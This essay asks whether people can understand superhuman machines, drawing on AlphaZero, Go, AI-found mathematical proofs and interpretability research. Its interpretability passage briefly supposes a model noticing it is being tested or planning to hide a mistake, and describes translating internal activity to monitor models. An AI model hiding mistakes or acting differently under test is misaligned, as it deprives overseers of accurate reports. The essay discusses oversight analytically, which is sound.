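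In 1990 Adi Shamir built on this method to show that a weak verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it took astronomically long. Such problems include working out who would win many games with a limited number of moves if both sides played perfectly. So a verifier can be far less capable than the prover, which is encouraging for people who have to deal with superhuman minds.

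However, the verifier may learn almost nothing else. In the first example, you would be nearly certain that the networks were different without knowing where they differed. Some interactive proofs, called *zero-knowledge* proofs, are designed to reveal nothing except that the claim is true. A verifier can therefore check a claim almost perfectly without understanding why it is true.

The method also needs a precise claim. People can check a sum, but no formula can test whether a policy will make people's lives better. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed extending the idea to ordinary questions by having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, so that each could expose the other's mistakes. The mathematics assumes that the judge never makes an error in the simple steps, but human judges sometimes make such errors.

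Vinge suggested that after the Singularity, any goal that people could state and objectively measure might be attainable. He conceded that Nielsen had found exceptions. But even if the suggestion were true, it would apply to the goals whose results people could check most easily. They would have much more trouble judging a machine's work on goals that they can't state clearly or measure.

### An entity equal to humanity only in quantity

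A machine civilisation would not necessarily be hard to understand just because it produced as much as humanity does. If it consisted of a billion machine workers, each as able as an average adult and eight times as fast, every idea they had would be one that a person could have had. No individual could understand everything they did, just as no individual understands everything that humanity does. Economists, for example, can predict that a bad harvest will raise the price of bread, but they fail to predict most financial crises.

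In some respects the machines might be easier to understand than people. If the machines were copies of one model, researchers who studied one copy would learn about all of them. Researchers could also save a copy's state, rerun it under different conditions and read its records, none of which they can do with a human population.

In other respects the machines could be harder to understand. People understand one another partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and this may work badly for a machine that is as able as a person but has different motives. The machines' speed could also make them harder to follow. Machines working eight times as fast as people would live through a year's worth of events in about six and a half weeks. To machines a thousand times as fast, a four-year term of government would seem to last 4,000 years.

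In a 1996 essay, Vinge imagined a worldwide network of billions of minds that constantly merged and separated. A very large mind might form to solve a difficult problem and then split into "smaller souls", perhaps only human in size. Because the boundaries between minds would keep changing, it might be impossible to say who had made a promise or who was to blame for a mistake. Such a society would be unfamiliar even if none of its minds were cleverer than a person, because most of our ways of understanding a society, from history to law, assume that individuals persist.

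The amount of work may be the most important difference. Every human discovery is understood by at least its discoverer, but nobody understands a machine's discovery until they study it. Suppose that understanding a result takes a tenth as long as finding it. If machines produced as much research as humanity does, people could keep up by spending a tenth of their research time on it, but if machines produced ten times as much, keeping up would take all of that time.

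Li estimated that the capacity to run AI agents was growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, going from matching human civilisation's output to producing ten times as much would take about a year and a half. People could still understand any result they chose to study, but there would be more and more results that no human understood.

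## What people have understood of machines that outperform them

Chess programs have been stronger than every human player for about twenty years, and Go programs for about ten. In 2026 machines began to solve mathematical problems that no specialist had been able to solve. In each field people have tried to learn from the machines' results, and their experience is some of the best evidence on how well a weaker mind can understand a stronger one.

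### New ideas for grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so its ideas could easily have been foreign to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the program for chess ideas that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

For each position, AlphaZero's neural network produces long lists of numbers on the way to choosing a move. Call one such list *z*. The researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it considered and rejected. They treated a concept as a set of weights *v*, one for each number in the list, such that

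*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ comes from a position on the preferred line and *z*⁻ from the matching position on a rejected line. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. A concept is therefore a feature that is stronger in the positions AlphaZero steers towards.

Schut and colleagues discarded any of AlphaZero's concepts that human games already contained or that a second network couldn't learn from examples. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack, but that this knowledge is "not beyond human grasp".

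Four players are so small a sample that, if each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved by luck one time in sixteen. Practice may also explain part of the gain, because a strong player who has seen a few such puzzles learns to look for unusual moves. The selection of concepts matters even more, because an idea that was impossible to teach would probably have failed the test with the second network, and the grandmasters would never have seen it. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, but it doesn't show how much.

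In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves played by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the move the program would have made. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns, about 10,000 per move.

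Professionals began to make significantly better decisions once superhuman programs existed. They also played more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

Copying a program's moves could produce some of the same results as understanding them. A Go player who memorised the openings a program plays most often would score well when a similar program evaluated the game, and a memorised move would count as new the first time a professional played it. But Go games soon reach positions nobody has seen before, where memory is little help, so improvement late in the game would be better evidence of understanding than improvement in the opening.

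Professional players are still much weaker than the programs. A person can learn the idea behind a move but can't examine thousands of positions a second, so part of a machine's advantage may remain even if people can learn all the ideas behind its moves.

### Seventeen million lines

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that commentators at first took for a mistake, the 37th of the second game. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks that mathematics may have just had its own Move 37. Go players could see the whole of Move 37 at once, whereas the proof that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs.

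The hypothesis itself is short. For numbers *s* greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other numbers, including complex ones. The Riemann hypothesis states that whenever *ζ*(*s*) = 0, either *s* is one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, or the real part of *s* is exactly ½. Mathematicians care because the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

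In Lean, this statement takes only a few lines. A proof is more code that derives the statement from basic axioms, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This checking requires no knowledge of prime numbers.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

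1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The checks therefore leave almost no doubt, and none of them required anyone to follow the argument.

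At ten seconds a line, one person working full time would need about 24 years to read the code. Alpöge also has a version in ordinary mathematical language, which he at first said was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this figure was a joke and the real length was 60,000 pages. He also bet that most of it was unnecessary.

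*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge is only a partial exception, because although he guided Claude for months, by his own account it "far outpaced" him near the end.

Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a very early reading, the proof seemed to draw on the full power of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of work that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. He expected that understanding the rest would take some time, though it would help that mathematicians could ask Alpöge questions. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks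 extracting the main ideas will take years. On 1 December, less than two weeks after the release, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

A proof that people can read is not necessarily more reliable. On the same day as Alpöge, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, Torres reports, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Readers may learn more from Masullo's draft than from Alpöge's code, even if the draft's argument fails.

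Having both a written proof and a Lean proof doesn't always help either, because the two may not match. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. Lean can establish that the theorem is true without establishing that the written proof is correct.

### What the Fields medallists wanted

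On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that doing so is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could crowd out new ideas.

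Their argument depends on how mathematicians have usually made progress. Until recently, only someone with new insight could solve a famous problem, so a solution reliably showed that somebody had understood something. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the argument until, in the best cases, a student could learn it from a textbook. If a machine can find the answer first and publish it in a form nobody can follow, a solution no longer shows that anyone has gained an insight.

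A week earlier, Tao had given the example of whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. He pointed out that the answer makes little practical difference, because engineers and weather forecasters already model fluids well. The problem's value was in the methods people would invent to solve it, and Tao worried that an AI solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

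By November Tao could describe how one such proof worked. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, had proved that the equations can break down even when no outside force acts on the fluid. The computer builds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution must exist close by. Tao noted that this was one of the routes experts had expected, and that somebody still needed to write a proper version of the paper. People could therefore still understand the AI proof's strategy, though the proof may have removed much of the incentive to invent a better one.

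More than 7,000 people signed the medallists' declaration within days, but others disagreed. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics is in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages in papers published over several decades, more than any one person can fully absorb. He sees verified machine proofs as more results they can use in this way.

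Nguyen is right that no mathematician understands everything they use. But somebody once understood each part of the classification well enough to write it down, as with the parts of a Boeing 747. For most of Alpöge's 17 million lines, there may never have been such a person. In the other reply, M. Levent Doğan accuses the medallists of overlooking their own profession's part in the problem. Universities have rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing results efficiently.

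In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than the medallists. They argue that a proof must be something people can share, follow and gain insight from. By that definition, the Lean code is not a proof. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it doesn't affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and people can now rely on the hypothesis to prove other results.

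OpenAI seems to have accepted part of the criticism. When it released three more results on 26 October, it called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to guide groups that would study them. The experts recommended a different approach for each result. OpenAI published the proof of the local smoothing conjecture directly, in ordinary language and in Lean.

The local smoothing conjecture says, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so they are much less concentrated at a typical moment than at the worst one. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* ("OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs"), the key to the new proof for all dimensions was an additional differential equation that the model constructed. People could therefore name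 the decisive step within days, but an expert who understood the proof would also know why that equation was worth trying and where else it might work.

Another of the results shows that a definite answer can be of little use to people by itself. Computer scientists had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that certain logical puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they grow. Hundreds of papers used it to argue that other problems were hard too. OpenAI's system proved the hypothesis false. Researchers now have to reconsider how much faster many kinds of computation could be, but Yang reports that finding the faster algorithms will still take a lot of work. Two of the three experts leading the study of this result helped to propose the hypothesis.

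### When understanding came quickly

People understood some AI results within days or weeks. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. The Decoder reports that within a week of publication, other researchers had adapted the proof's main technique to disprove a second major conjecture, which is about the best evidence there could be that they understood it.

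The *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, is a more recent example. It requires only that the zeros keep a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that experts had worked out how the proof works by 19 October. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but this one combined known ideas in a way nobody had thought of. Two of the people working to understand it, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered some of the techniques it used.

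| AI-assisted result of 2026 | Form of the proof | What people understood early on |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | Written | Enough to reuse the technique within a week |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Written | How the proof combines known ideas |
| Breakdown of the Euler equations for fluids | Written for human readers, with a Lean version | Most, by Tao's ranking of three results from November |
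| Navier–Stokes without outside forces | Readable in principle, with a Lean version | The general strategy |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean only | Which areas of mathematics it uses |

Length and presentation explain much of this pattern. The proofs that people understood quickly were written in ordinary mathematical language and used ideas that some living expert already knew well. People took longest to understand the one proof that came without a readable text. Difficulty probably matters too, since the Riemann hypothesis is also the hardest problem in the table.

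The fastest reaction came in cryptography. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. It was a candidate for an American standard that would resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described an attack on HAWK that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found with one researcher, in 60 hours and for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026).

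The attack effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Each extra bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts that work by far more than half. A scheme that took 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take only 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

HAWK's designers knew their scheme better than anyone, so they could see exactly which of its properties the attack exploited. They probably understood the attack, but the withdrawal alone doesn't prove that, because they could have withdrawn the scheme once they were convinced the attack worked. They may also have had more than a day to study it, if Anthropic warned them before publishing. If the attack was easy to follow once found, it is more striking that reviewers had missed it for two years.

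### Looking inside the machine

People can also try to understand a machine by studying how it works rather than its results. For neural networks, this is called *interpretability*. Researchers can record every number inside a network and change any of them to see what happens. For several years, many hoped this would eventually produce a full account of how a model thinks.

On 3 December Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that this had proved difficult to obtain, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text does seem to be working. Anthropic already uses such translations to monitor its models in use, although the team does not think they are reliable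 enough to be the main defence.

A partial translation can be useful without explaining how the machine works. A doctor can learn from a thermometer that a patient is ill without knowing the cause. Similarly, if the translated text shows that a model has noticed it is taking a test, or plans to hide a mistake, its developers can investigate even if they don't know how the network produced that plan.

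It is hard to know what the translation leaves out. A sentence can't include all the information in thousands of numbers, and a fluent summary may be wrong. For simple cases, researchers can test a translation by changing the internal activity and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the text implies. But a translator that writes in human language can only use human concepts. If a model used a concept that people had no words for, the translator would have to describe it at length, substitute the nearest familiar one or omit it. Readers might not be able to tell which it had done.

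Schut and colleagues avoided having to name AlphaZero's concepts by teaching them through examples. That worked for a few concepts in a game with simple rules and a clear winner. A language model deals with far more subjects, and in many of them nobody can check a student's answers.

Present models are in most ways not far beyond people, and their developers have complete access to them. Even so, one of the leading interpretability teams has stopped aiming for full understanding, at least for now. This suggests that a much more capable machine would be hard to understand by inspecting it. It is weaker evidence that such understanding is impossible, since the team chose a horizon of only 18 months, partly because it wanted results soon.

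### Minds much further ahead

Vinge's unknowability claim is about minds that are different in kind from ours. It isn't clear that any of the machines in these examples differ from us in that way. The language models learned from human writing, and their proofs mostly use concepts that people invented. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador analyses the fields of mathematics that the proof draws on. He notes that he is not a mathematician, but writes that, as far as experts can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's deep search through possible moves. If he is right, the proof is hard to understand because it is enormous, and more time, more readers or a shorter version would help.

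AlphaZero is a better test in one respect, because it did not learn its concepts from people. The grandmasters' success in learning from it is mild evidence against the view that a mind with a different origin must be incomprehensible. But the rules of chess fit on a page, and AlphaZero models nothing beyond the board. A mind with unfamiliar concepts about physics or society could be much harder to learn from.

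The examples are also a biased sample. In each, people chose the problem and could recognise a good answer. A machine with ideas that people couldn't grasp at all might answer questions nobody had thought to ask, or give answers whose value nobody could judge. Such cases would rarely appear in a list of impressive results, so their absence is very weak evidence that they don't occur.

Predicting what machines will be able to do has sometimes been harder than checking what they have done. In October 2026 Tao said on a podcast that the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond AI, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof appeared five weeks later, as Zador recounts. Tao is one of the best mathematicians alive and had worked closely with AI, and the machine was not far enough beyond him to be a Power. Bostrom and Finney argued that people could predict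 the broad outcomes of a superior mind's actions without understanding its thoughts. That may be true once people know what the mind can do, but Tao misjudged what AI could do.

Machines might close the gap themselves by learning to explain. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao said that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". An AI system could do some of this work. It would have to make the 60,000-page argument 60 times shorter to bring it down to about the length of Masullo's draft. Lean could confirm that the shorter proof was valid, but people would have to judge whether the accompanying explanation gave the real reason the proof worked, perhaps by trying the ideas on new problems.

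The Riemann proof could become a test of the unknowability claim, but not for some time. A failure to understand the proof in two weeks is not evidence for the claim, since mathematicians have often needed years to absorb a difficult human proof. If, after several decades and with the best teaching that machines can offer, no person could use the proof's ideas on a new problem, while machines that learned from the same lessons did so easily, that would be evidence that the human mind cannot grasp those ideas. A textbook version would show that people can understand this proof, though a more capable machine could still produce one that they can't.
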